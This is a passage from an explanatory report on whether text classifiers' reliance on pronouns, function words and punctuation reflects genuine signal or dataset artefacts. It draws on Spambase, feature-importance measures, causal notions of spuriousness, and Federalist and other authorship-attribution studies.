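# Pronouns and Punctuation in Text Classifiers: Genuine Signal or Dataset Artefact?

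## What does it mean that a pronoun or a comma is important to a classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, praise or complaint, and human or machine writing. A learning algorithm works out the classifier's rules from examples marked with the right answers, called labels. The finished classifier may rely partly on very small details, such as how often "you" occurs or how many exclamation marks a text contains. Such a cue is genuine signal if it carries information about the label wherever the task is posed, and a dataset artefact if it goes with the label only in this one collection because of how somebody put the collection together.

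Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails from 1999, illustrates the problem, which its creators pointed out themselves. Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999) document the collection in *SPAM E-mail Database*, which lists 1,813 messages as spam and 2,788 as not spam. They worked at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Palo Alto, California, and reduced each message to 57 numbers, or features. Forty-eight give the percentage of words in the message that match a particular word, six give the percentage of characters that match a particular character, and three measure runs of capital letters. The features listed at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, include "you", "your", "our" and "!", as well as "george" and "650".

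Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, give the average rates for the words and characters that differ most between the two classes. Some of them are these:

| Feature | Average in legitimate mail (%) | Average in spam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| you | 1.27 | 2.26 |
| your | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| our | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| ! | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| free | 0.07 | 0.52 |
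| hp | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| george | 1.27 | 0.00 |

The word "george" has the largest gap. George Forman, one of the dataset's four creators, donated the data, and the telephone number in the documentation file begins with 650, the local area code. The file gives the frequency of "650" only as an average over all mail, 0.12% of words. On the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) page, the creators explain that the name and area code indicate legitimate mail because the legitimate messages came from filed work and personal email, while the spam came from their postmaster and from people who had kept their junk mail. They add that such words are useful in a personalized filter, but that anyone building a general one must either hide them from the classifier or "get a very wide collection of non-spam".

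The word "george" is a good cue for George Forman's inbox but an artefact for everybody else's. The documentation doesn't cover "you". Spam mostly tries to sell something to a stranger, so it makes sense that it would address the reader often and emphatically. But the 1.27% rate for legitimate mail comes from the filed correspondence of some people around one research laboratory, and the rate in other people's mail may differ. The gap between 1.27% and the 2.26% rate for spam could reflect both the nature of spam and the habits of those correspondents, and the averages cannot separate the two.

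### How a text becomes numbers

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) splits a classifier into two functions. A feature function turns the text into a list of numbers, *x*. A classification function, with parameters learned from labelled examples, turns *x* into a label. In the simplest design, *x* holds one count per vocabulary word and ignores word order, so it is called a bag of words.

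Software must split text into units, or tokens, before it can count words. In Spambase, a word is any string of letters and digits between characters that are neither. By that rule, "Don't miss our offer, George!" has six words, since the apostrophe splits "Don't" into "Don" and "t". The rate of "our" is one in six, or 16.7%. The exclamation mark is one of 29 characters, including spaces, so its rate is 3.4%. The comma is not counted, because Spambase has features for the semicolon, opening parenthesis, opening square bracket, exclamation mark, dollar sign and number sign, but none for commas or full stops. Part of a text can be important to a classifier only if the feature function captures it. Modern neural classifiers usually take in nearly all of the text. Their tokens are words, fragments of words and, commonly, individual punctuation marks, and they also use the order of the tokens.

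Function words, such as "the", "of", "not" and "will", serve a grammatical purpose and carry little content of their own. They include pronouns such as "I" and "you", and this report counts possessives such as "your" as pronouns. Punctuation serves a similar purpose in writing by separating and grouping words or by marking a question or an exclamation. Stop words are very frequent words on a fixed list that text-processing software often discards before training. Most stop words are function words, but the choice of words is a convention, so "not" may appear on one list and be missing from another.

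Function words and punctuation tend to be spread more evenly across texts than content words, as the statistics that Hopkins and colleagues give for their 57 features show. "You" has the highest average rate of the 48 words, 1.66%, against 0.09% for "money". At those rates, a 200-word message contains "you" about three times, while "money" appears about once in five such messages. The documentation also gives each feature's standard deviation as a percentage of its average, which measures how unevenly the feature is spread over the messages. The five lowest values of the 57 belong to "you" (107%), "your", "will", "all" and the opening parenthesis. For "money" the value is 470%. Because function words and punctuation appear in nearly every text of reasonable length, a classifier can use their rates whatever the text is about.

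Function words and punctuation are also easy to overlook. Writers think about what they want to say and seldom about how often they use "of". People who build datasets read the examples for content too. Spambase's creators warned about a first name that made up more than 1% of the words in the legitimate mail. If that mail had instead been short of commas, probably no one would have noticed.

### Four measures of importance

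Feature importance is a score for how much a model's output or accuracy depends on a cue. There are many such scores. Four of them are easy to work out by hand on a toy rule for Spambase that Hastie and colleagues offer as an illustration:

score = 0.2 × (% "you") − 0.3 × (% "george")

The rule classifies a message as spam if its score is above zero. A message with the average rates for spam gets 0.2 × 2.26 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.45, and one with the average rates for legitimate mail gets 0.2 × 1.27 − 0.3 × 1.27 = −0.13, so the rule classifies both correctly.

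The simplest measure of a feature's importance is its coefficient, the number that multiplies it in a linear model. In this example the coefficients are 0.2 for "you" and −0.3 for "george". Logistic regression, the most common linear classifier, turns a score *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). With these coefficients, one more percentage point of "you" would multiply the odds of spam by e^0.2, about 1.22, and one more point of "george" would multiply them by e^−0.3, about 0.74. But the size of a coefficient depends on the feature's unit. If "you" were measured per thousand words instead of per hundred, its coefficient would shrink to 0.02 and every prediction would stay the same. Analysts therefore often multiply each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation. In Spambase the standard deviations are 1.78 for "you" and 3.37 for "george", which gives 0.36 and −1.01. By this measure,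 "george" has almost three times the weight of "you".

Permutation importance is the drop in a trained model's accuracy when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the test messages and leaves the other features unchanged. Suppose two spam messages contain "you" at 1% and 2% and no "george", while two legitimate ones contain "you" at 1% and 2% and "george" at 2% and 4%. The toy rule classifies all four correctly. After "george" is shuffled, each message has an even chance of receiving a value that fits its class, so accuracy falls on average from 100% to 50%, and the importance of "george" is 50 percentage points. Shuffling "you" doesn't change the accuracy, because all four messages contain some "you", and any amount is enough for the rule to call a message spam when "george" is absent. The permutation importance of "you" on these four messages is therefore zero, even though its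 coefficient is 0.2.

SHAP values (the name is short for Shapley additive explanations) apply to a single prediction. They rest on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this text and its average output. With *n* features, the share of feature *j* is

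φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *j*, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have the values found in this text and the others vary as they do in the data. The result is the change in this average output when *j* is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

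The averaging matters when features work together. Hastie and colleagues also give a rule that marks a message as spam only if "george" is below 0.6% and "you" is above 1.5%. Suppose half of all messages meet each condition, independently of the other, and count spam as 1 and other mail as 0. The average output is then 1/4. For a message that meets both conditions, revealing "george" first raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, and revealing "you" then raises it to 1. In the opposite order, "you" adds 1/4 and "george" adds 1/2. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 3/8, and these add up to 3/4, the difference between this message's output and the average.

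In a linear model, every order gives the same result, and a feature's share is its coefficient times its value minus its average, or coefficient × (value − average). For a message with the average word rates of spam, the share of "you" is 0.2 × (2.26 − 1.66) = 0.12, while "george", which does not occur in the message, has a larger share of −0.3 × (0 − 0.77) = 0.23.

Gradient-based attribution starts from the slope of the model's output, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. In a linear model, the slope is just the coefficient. A neural network has no single coefficient per word, because each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Software can compute a slope for each number, and a common variant multiplies each slope by its number and adds up the products. A token with the vector (1, 2) and the slopes (0.3, −0.1) scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. For the toy rule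 and the same average spam message, this variant gives "you" 0.2 × 2.26 = 0.45 and "george" −0.3 × 0 = 0, whereas SHAP gave "george" the larger share. Both calculations are correct. They differ because SHAP compares the message with an average one, while slope times value, in a linear model, compares it with a message in which both rates are zero.

### What the scores have in common

The importance of a feature varies just as much between models fitted to the real data. Hastie and colleagues trained a logistic model that adds up one smooth curve per feature. Of the 16 features that passed their significance tests, "george" has the coefficient furthest from zero, −5.003, against 0.674 for the exclamation mark. "You" and "your" are not among the 16, although only "george" has a larger gap between the class averages. Each effect in that model is what a feature adds after accounting for all the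 others, and "you" evidently added little. In a second model, a sum of many small decision trees, the exclamation mark ranks first, "your" seventh, "george" ninth and "you" twelfth.

The authors also removed "george" from the first model, and the area under the ROC curve fell by less than 0.01. This area is the probability that a random spam message gets a higher score than a random legitimate one. Presumably "hp", "edu" and other traces of the same correspondents compensated for the loss. A feature can therefore be called "the most important" only for a particular measure and model. A later section discusses whether importance scores reliably show what a model uses.

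A more basic limit applies to all these numbers. The textbook's first model misclassified about 5.5% of a test set of 1,536 messages drawn at random from the same 4,601. This is an in-domain test, because the test and training data come from the same collection. An out-of-domain test uses data from a different collection, such as an accountant's mail. The word "george" helps in the in-domain test because the test messages come from the same files as the training messages, but it can do serious harm in an out-of-domain test. The toy rule gives a legitimate message with an ordinary 1.27% of "you" and no "george" a score of 0.25 and marks it as spam, as it does every other message that contains "you" but not "george". Hopkins and colleagues single out this kind of error as very undesirable.

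Wang and Culotta found the same thing when they trained a bag-of-words logistic regression to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. Among the words with large coefficients, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted towards a positive classification, but so did "spielberg", though naming a director is not praise. On the negative side, "seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger coefficient than "failure". Wang and Culotta note that such words often don't reduce measured accuracy, because training and test data share the same correlations. An analyst who ranked words by coefficient would therefore not have learned from an in-domain test that the ranking was misleading.

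All four measures describe what a trained model's output or accuracy depends on. The algorithm that fitted the model's parameters to a dataset had information about which words went with which labels, but not why. If the donor's name had been Martha, "martha" would presumably have received the large negative coefficient. One would therefore expect a high score for "you" or a comma whether the cue is genuine signal or an artefact of the collection.

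## What makes a cue genuine rather than an artefact?

Telling signal from artefact requires knowing why a cue and a label are correlated. They can become correlated in four main ways, all of which can produce the same statistics in a dataset.

### How a word and a label become linked

A word can help determine the label. Someone sorting sentences into praise and complaint would call "The film was not good" a complaint, but would call it praise without the "not".

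The thing being labelled can also influence the wording. Writers differ in how often they use "of" or commas, and they have these habits before anyone labels the text with their name. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey of research on identifying writers, describes an experiment that Baayen and colleagues published in 2002. Eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts in three genres on fixed topics, and a program had to tell the students apart two at a time. It was right in 81.5% of cases using the rates of 60 function words, and in 88.1% using those of 50 function words and eight punctuation marks. The researchers matched the comparisons for topic and genre, so neither can easily explain the result.

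Sometimes a third factor influences both the word and the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, suggest that people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing. Reviewers of novels presumably also write "she" and "he" more often, because they have characters to discuss. In a dataset that mixes reviews of novels and clothing, the type of product would then be a confounder, linking "she" to praise even though the pronoun itself expresses none.

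Finally, the way texts are selected for a dataset can link a word to a label. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with high scores in this dataset and perhaps nowhere else, and so will any word that reviewers of horror films favour. The choice of emails similarly linked "George" to legitimate mail in Spambase.

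A link between a word and a label is genuine if the word helps to determine the label or if the thing labelled influences the word. It is an artefact if it comes only from a confounder or from how the texts were collected. A word can be linked to a label for several of these reasons at once. In natural language inference, a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A "not" in the second sentence can produce a contradiction. But Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that crowdworkers, who are paid to write such examples, also tend to negate the first sentence when they need a contradiction. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. The weight that a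 classifier gives to "not" may therefore be only partly justified.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues separate these cases with two probabilities, which they adapt from the theory of causation. Write *X* for one word or other feature of a text, *C* for the rest of the text, and *Y* for the label. Y(X = x) is the label that the text would have if *X* were *x*. For a feature value *x* and a label *y*, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

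PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, C, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, C, Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in a text with both the word and the label, replacing the word with a random one that fits the gap changes the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in a text with neither, putting the word in makes the label appear. Averaging over texts gives one PN and one PS for each word and label. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose replacements and people could label the results, though they think knowledge of the task is often enough to judge whether a value is high or low.

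Suppose that "very", "so", "really" and "never" fit equally well in place of "not" in the complaint "The film was not good". The first three turn the sentence into praise and "never" doesn't, so PN is 3/4. For PS, we start with two sentences of praise. "The film was very good" becomes a complaint when "not" replaces "very". "The film was very long, but I loved every minute" remains praise after the same change, so PS over these two sentences is 1/2.

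"The film was not good!" is still a complaint if a full stop replaces the exclamation mark, so the exclamation mark's PN is zero. Adding one to "The film was very good" doesn't make it a complaint, so its PS is also zero. Joshi and colleagues draw this contrast between punctuation, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a review's label, and negation, which is necessary but not sufficient.

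They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, which makes both cues spurious to some degree. But a classifier should ignore the exclamation mark, whereas it should use "not" together with the words around it. It goes wrong with "not" only if it predicts a complaint whenever the word appears. *UNMASK* (2026) describes how to look for this kind of error by collecting texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one the cue usually goes with, then checking whether the classifier still predicts the usual label more often than it does where the cue is absent. A later section covers Joshi and colleagues' training experiments on the two types of cue.

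Joshi and colleagues concede that almost no word is sufficient in every context, so nearly every feature is spurious under a strict reading of the definition. They recommend treating features with high PS as non-spurious in practice. Context can also make an irrelevant word relevant. The title "Titanic" normally has no bearing on whether a review is favourable, but it does if the review says that another film is on a similar level. Whether punctuation is a genuine cue depends on the label. An exclamation mark might well influence annotators if they had to grade how strongly a reviewer felt.

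The formula for the probability of sufficiency (PS) also fits negation less well than it seems to. It starts from texts with the other label, so for complaints it tests only what happens when "not" is added to praise. That excludes "not bad", the usual example of why "not" doesn't suffice for a complaint, because "bad" was already a complaint. If all reviews were two-word phrases like "very good" and "very bad", the PS of "not" for complaints would be 1. It is lower in real reviews mainly because adding one "not" seldom turns a paragraph of praise into a complaint. Joshi and colleagues are still right that "not" alone is a poor guide to the label, but PS captures only part of the reason.

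### Should any single word predict the label?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes a much stricter view, arguing that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task meant to test language understanding. If two labels are equally common, half of the texts that contain "amazing" should be positive and half negative, and the same should hold for "not", "the" and every other word. The paper's reason is that meaning comes from how words combine. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

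Much of the disagreement over this standard is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting real film reviews. They consider it misleading only when the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. A spam filter does not need linguistic competence, so their standard gives no reason to stop one from using "you".

Gardner and colleagues also model how people introduce such correlations. In their model, a person draws texts from a perfectly balanced supply. Whenever a text contains the word and is negative, the person discards it with probability *r* and draws again. Among the collected texts with the word, the share of positive ones is then 1/(2 − r). If *r* is 1/13, then out of 13 positive and 13 negative texts one negative text drops out on average, and 13 of the remaining 25, or 52%, are positive. Collecting more texts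 in the same way leaves the share at 52%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results of human bias often look like this, not that anyone actually builds datasets this way.

To detect such an imbalance, they calculate a z-statistic, which measures how far a share lies from its expected value in units of chance variation:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of the label among texts with the word, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and *n* is the number of texts with the word. If the labels are balanced and 52% of the texts with a word are positive, 400 such texts give z = 0.02/0.025 = 0.8, which is well within the range expected by chance. With 10,000 texts, z = 0.02/0.005 = 4, and chance would produce a value that high about three times in 100,000.

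A single test at the 1% level has its threshold at about 2.3. But Gardner and colleagues test some 28,000 words at once, so they divide the 1% by 28,000 to avoid false alarms, which raises the threshold to about 4.96. A word at 52% needs roughly 15,400 texts to cross it. With two balanced labels, the smallest share that crosses the same threshold shrinks quickly as the word becomes more common:

| Texts that contain the word | Share of positive texts needed |
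|---|---|
| 400 | 62.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.2% |

Very frequent words therefore cross the threshold with only a tiny imbalance between labels. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset from Stanford University. The words "for" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the "neutral" label, which means that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. They removed punctuation before counting, so they have no result for the comma, but the arithmetic would be the same for any punctuation mark that appears in most texts.

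They also counted every occurrence of a word separately, even within one example, which raises the scores of function words in particular. If a word appears twice in each of 10,000 texts, *n* becomes 20,000 and a share of 52% gives z = 5.7 instead of 4, even though the number of texts is the same. A high z-statistic means that an imbalance is probably real, not that it is large. A rule that relied on a 52% word alone would be wrong 48% of the time, though a classifier can combine many such weak cues.

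Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing every word doesn't achieve what Gardner and colleagues want. Their example is a training set of four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. But a program can still memorize the pairs, and it will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn in this dataset.

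### Informative words and invariant labels

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies to Gardner and colleagues by distinguishing two properties. A word is informative if the label is more or less likely when the word is present. A label is invariant to a word if changing the word in a given text does not change the label. He uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that neither property determines the other.

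In this grammar, sentences that praise pizza and sentences that criticize sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4. Sentences that criticize pizza and sentences that praise sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.375 and 0.125, so 75% of the sentences about pizza are positive, which makes "pizza" informative. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the sentence positive, so the label is invariant to the dish. Informative words with an invariant label are the artefacts worth removing, because α could easily have the opposite sign among people who prefer sushi.

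A word can also determine the label without being informative on its own. Suppose that writers use a negated verb in exactly half of their sentences, whatever their opinion. Then "delicious" occurs as often in complaints ("wasn't delicious") as in praise, and neither the adjective nor the negation is informative on its own, although changing either one reverses the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky's four reviews also have this property. Now suppose, more realistically, that writers negate only one sentence in ten. "Delicious" is then positive 90% of the time, without any bias on anyone's part.

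Eisenstein concludes that almost every word in real data will be informative to some extent, and that identifying the harmful cases requires knowledge of the task. This seems right, so a high z-statistic is a reason to investigate what a word does in the task. He also explains that the distinction matters outside the training data because the frequency with which people use certain words together differs between collections, while the words' meanings are fairly stable. A classifier that has learned that pizza is good may fail in another town, where "delicious" will probably still be a compliment.

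### Labels about the source

All the tests so far change a word and then look at the label. This makes sense when the label depends on what the text says. But other labels record who or what produced the text.

Suppose an editor deletes a comma from an essay by writer A. A is still the author, so PN is zero. Adding a comma to an essay by writer B doesn't make A its author, so PS is also zero. The same is true of every word in the essay, and even of A's signature at the bottom. On these definitions, every cue to authorship is completely irrelevant, including the function words and punctuation marks that distinguished the Dutch students. Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label, all else being equal. If one interprets this in terms of swapping words, as they do in their method, the result is the same.

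None of these authors draws this conclusion. It follows from applying their definitions to a task they weren't designed for, since Joshi and colleagues assume that the words influence the label, whereas in authorship tasks the label influences the words. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, call predicting an effect from its cause "causal learning" and predicting a cause from its effect "anticausal learning". They count identifying an author's attributes as anticausal and note that manipulating an effect does not change its cause.

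They put the sentiment of reviews in the same group, because the writer's opinion comes before the review. But the direction can depend on how the data was collected. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the label influences the text if writers state their intention before writing, but the text influences the label if other people infer the intention from the text. Similarly, an annotator who reads "The film was good" instead of "The film was not good" will choose a different label, but editing the review doesn't change the two stars that the reviewer gave the film. By the formula, "not" is necessary for the annotator's label and irrelevant to the reviewer's stars, but that doesn't make it an artefact in the second case.

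An obvious repair is to reverse the test, so that one changes the label and looks at the word. Eisenstein gives a formula for this in passing:

P( X₁ | do(Y := y), Z )

The expression do(Y := y) means intervening to set the label to *y*, rather than finding texts that already have it, and *Z* is whatever stays fixed. For authorship, one could have B write the essay instead of A, on the same subject, and see whether the rate of commas changes.

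What stays fixed matters a good deal, since writers influence almost everything about their texts, including the subject. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received only the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers in computational linguistics and, for each paper, had to name one senior and one early-career researcher who worked on the topic. At least one of the two was a co-author of the paper in 53% of cases, against 12% when the model received only five keywords. Style may have helped a little, since the abstracts are samples of the authors' prose, but the question was about the topic. If the topic is free to vary, it passes the reversed test easily, because a different researcher would have written about something else. Whether that makes the topic a genuine cue depends on whether the aim is to find out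 who wrote this paper or who can be recognized by style.

### Does the causal direction resolve the problem?

Veitch and colleagues approach the matter differently. They begin with a nuisance, *Z*, which is information that an analyst thinks should not influence the prediction, such as the topic. X(z) is the text as it would have been with the nuisance set to *z* and all else equal. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, for any two values *z* and *z′*,

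f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

The condition concerns the prediction and the nuisance, which here is topic, so it doesn't matter that deleting a comma leaves the author unchanged. If A's essay had been about politics instead of culture, the classifier should still predict A. It may use any habit that A would have kept on the other topic, possibly including comma use. To this extent, the approach resolves the problem.

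Nobody can observe the essay that A would have written, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions we can check in ordinary data. The conditions depend on the causal direction. When the label influences the text, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of the nuisance among texts with the same label. When the text influences the label and a confounder links the label and the nuisance, the predictions must be independent of the nuisance across all texts.

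Suppose A wrote 80 of 100 articles on culture and 20 of 100 on politics, and B wrote the others. A perfect classifier will attribute 80% of the culture articles and 20% of the politics articles to A. Its predictions vary with topic across all articles, but not among A's own articles. It therefore satisfies the condition for a label that influences the text, while the other condition would wrongly count against it. Veitch and colleagues stress that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so passing the right check doesn't prove invariance.

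They tested this on function words in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They assigned each review a random value and altered "the" and "a" to reveal it, for example by writing "thexxxxx" for "the". They then selected reviews so that the value matched the review score in only 30% of cases, which made the altered words useful to a classifier even though the alterations had nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion. When they trained a classifier with a penalty based on the right condition, switching the alteration changed its predicted label in as few as 1.4% of cases. With the wrong condition, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and strong penalties based on that condition also reduced accuracy.

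But the approach leaves the choice of nuisance to the analyst, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as spurious is a judgement about the particular problem. For natural language inference, they choose the presence of negation words as the nuisance. Joshi and colleagues think the correct label depends on negation, so a classifier should not be made invariant to it. Wang's survey mentions a similar difficulty in research on blogs. Diary entries favoured first-person forms, while entries that commented on outside material favoured third-person ones, and this explained patterns that might otherwise have been attributed to the writers' gender. An analyst who treats genre as a nuisance will discount those pronouns. But if one gender did write more diaries wherever people blog, the pronouns would be a reliable, though indirect, sign of gender.

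Some cues are influenced by both the label and the nuisance. Veitch and colleagues point out that an invariant classifier leaves these out, even when they would be useful in every setting. Many function words are probably of this kind. Wang describes a study of Greek newspaper articles by two authors, in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with the topic. Leaving out such cues would have reduced accuracy at identifying the author only slightly in that study. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that did not depend on topic, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the author fell from 96% to 93%, while its accuracy at identifying the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, which is chance. However, two authors are not many, and genre may be harder to set aside than topic. In an experiment with 21 American students who each wrote on six topics in six genres, a classifier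 trained on five topics identified who wrote texts on the sixth with 94% accuracy. Its accuracy was 82% when the genre was new instead.

The comparison also requires data in which at least some topics have more than one author. If A writes only about culture and B only about politics, a difference in their comma use could come from the writers or from the topics, and no analysis of those articles can determine which. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) also switches the pairing of authors and topics between training and testing, so that a classifier that has learned the topics will name the wrong authors.

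Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, find the same difficulty with the common approach of building robust classifiers from only the causes of the label. The approach assumes that causal relations stay the same from one collection to the next, but when the label influences the text, the text contains no causes of the label to use. They instead rely on the parts of the text that the nuisance doesn't influence. They also keep the unstable parts, as a correction that can be refitted from a few labelled examples in each new setting. In Spambase, this would mean a general filter that ignores "george" and a small adjustment for George Forman's own inbox.

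## What do pronouns and punctuation reveal about a writer?

The best-known evidence that small words can identify a writer comes from *The Federalist*, a series of essays published anonymously in newspapers in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Mosteller and Wallace (1963) count 77 essays in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*. Alexander Hamilton wrote 43, James Madison 14 and John Jay five, and Hamilton and Madison both contributed to three more. Either Hamilton or Madison wrote each of the remaining twelve, but later lists of authors differ on which of the two it was.

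### Function words in *The Federalist*

Average sentence length does not distinguish Hamilton from Madison. In the undisputed essays, it is 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Mosteller and Wallace therefore looked for words whose rate depends on the writer but not much on the subject. "War" is unsuitable because either man would use it often in an essay on the armed forces and seldom in one on voting. The best single word they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

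Their main analysis turns word counts into odds by means of Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the word count if Hamilton wrote the essay, divided by its probability if Madison did. Historians can start from whatever initial odds they think right, and the words supply the ratio. In the simplest version, each word turns up at random at a steady rate, so its count follows the Poisson distribution, which describes rare and independent events. The logarithm of the ratio for one word is then

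x × ln(μH / μM) − w × (μH − μM)

Here *x* is the number of times the word occurs, *w* is the length of the essay in thousands of words, and μH and μM are the rates per thousand words at which Hamilton and Madison use the word. A positive result favours Hamilton, and a negative one favours Madison.

Mosteller and Wallace illustrate this with "also", at simplified rates of 0.25 for Hamilton and 0.50 for Madison. If a 2,000-word essay contains "also" four times, the result is 4 × ln(0.5) + 0.5 = −2.27, or odds of about 10 to 1 for Madison. "Upon" is far more powerful. By the same formula, a 2,000-word essay with no "upon" gives −5.67, or almost 300 to 1 for Madison. One "upon" reduces the odds to 16 to 1, and two make them about even. If the words vary independently, the analyst can add up their results.

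The real analysis was more cautious in two respects. Mosteller and Wallace had picked words because Hamilton's and Madison's rates looked different, and some of that difference was bound to be luck, so they moved each pair of rates closer together. Hamilton's known writings contained "also" 26 times in 94,000 words and Madison's 80 times in 114,000. That gives rates of 0.28 and 0.70 per thousand words, but Mosteller and Wallace used 0.31 and 0.67. They also replaced the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which lets a writer's rate vary from essay to essay. For one of Hamilton's essays, the Poisson distribution exaggerated the odds by a factor of more than 20,000.

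Mosteller and Wallace started with 165 candidate words and kept 30. They attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after they corrected for approximations in their method, followed by No. 56, at 800 to 1. For the others, the calculated odds were many thousands or millions to one, but Mosteller and Wallace advise against taking these figures literally because no formula allows for blunders or for one man's thorough revision of the other's draft. The historian Douglass Adair had already concluded from documents that Madison wrote all twelve. *An Accessible Python based Author Identification Process* repeats the analysis with modern text-mining tools and again finds that filler words help to identify the authors.

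The study also comes close to the reversed test from the previous section, which changes the writer and keeps the subject the same. Both men were defending the same constitution in the same series, and the method also worked on essays they wrote for other occasions.

### Which words kept their value

Correctly identifying who wrote the known essays is weak evidence that a method works if its word rates were calculated from those same essays. In a second, simpler analysis, Mosteller and Wallace therefore used half of the known essays to choose and weight 20 words, and tested them on the other half. The table gives the distance between the two authors' average scores, in standard deviations.

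| Words | Essays used to choose the words | Other essays |
|---|---|---|
| upon | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| as, at, by, of, on, there | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| although, commonly, consequently, considerable, enough, while, whilst | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| would | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| innovation, language, vigor, voice | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| destruction | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| All 20 words | 6.9 | 4.5 |

In the first half of the essays, "innovation", "language", "vigor" and "voice" together separated the authors better than the seven function words from "although" to "whilst". In the second half, those four words lost two thirds of their power to separate the authors, presumably because they had reflected the topics of the earlier essays. The function words lost much less of theirs, and "upon" lost none.

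There are no personal pronouns in the table. Mosteller and Wallace considered them together with auxiliary verbs, such as "would" and "have", and found only "would" useful enough to keep. They conclude that both kinds of word are "dangerously contextual". Many essays or passages hardly use "his", for instance, while a few use it constantly, as one would expect of a word that has to refer to a man. So the classic case for function words is largely a case for prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs, and it doesn't automatically extend to "he" or "I", even though software often puts all of these on the same list.

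### Whose commas are they?

Editors and printers may change small words in an essay before it reaches readers. Mosteller and Wallace worked mainly from a book edition that Hamilton had prepared. In that edition, disputed essay No. 51 contains "whilst" twice, and Hamilton added one of them, even though "whilst" is evidence for Madison. In No. 58, the book omits an "upon" that the newspaper had printed. Restoring it lowers the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. The odds remain in the millions to one because 29 other words also contribute, but one editorial change could have altered the result of a method that relied on "upon" alone.

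This objection applies more strongly to punctuation, since editors and printers change commas far more readily than words. Mosteller and Wallace did not count punctuation. The evidence that punctuation identifies writers is better for text that nobody has edited for print, such as, presumably, the Dutch students' essays in the previous section. On those essays, a program was more accurate with function words and punctuation than with function words alone.

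Editing can distort such a comparison in either direction. If one printer imposes the same rules on two authors' books, the difference in their comma use shrinks. If the authors have different publishers, house style can create a difference that wasn't in the manuscripts. A classifier relying on that difference would identify an author correctly only until the author changed publishers. Researchers can check for this by comparing editions or manuscripts, as Mosteller and Wallace did for words, or by testing the classifier on books the same author published elsewhere.

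### "I" and depression

Authorship concerns one person's habits, but many people have depression, so a cue to it has to appear despite their other differences. Psychologists have long suspected that depressed people say "I" more often because their attention turns inward. Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, combined 21 results from 3,758 people and found a correlation of 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.16. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share 1.7% of their variation.

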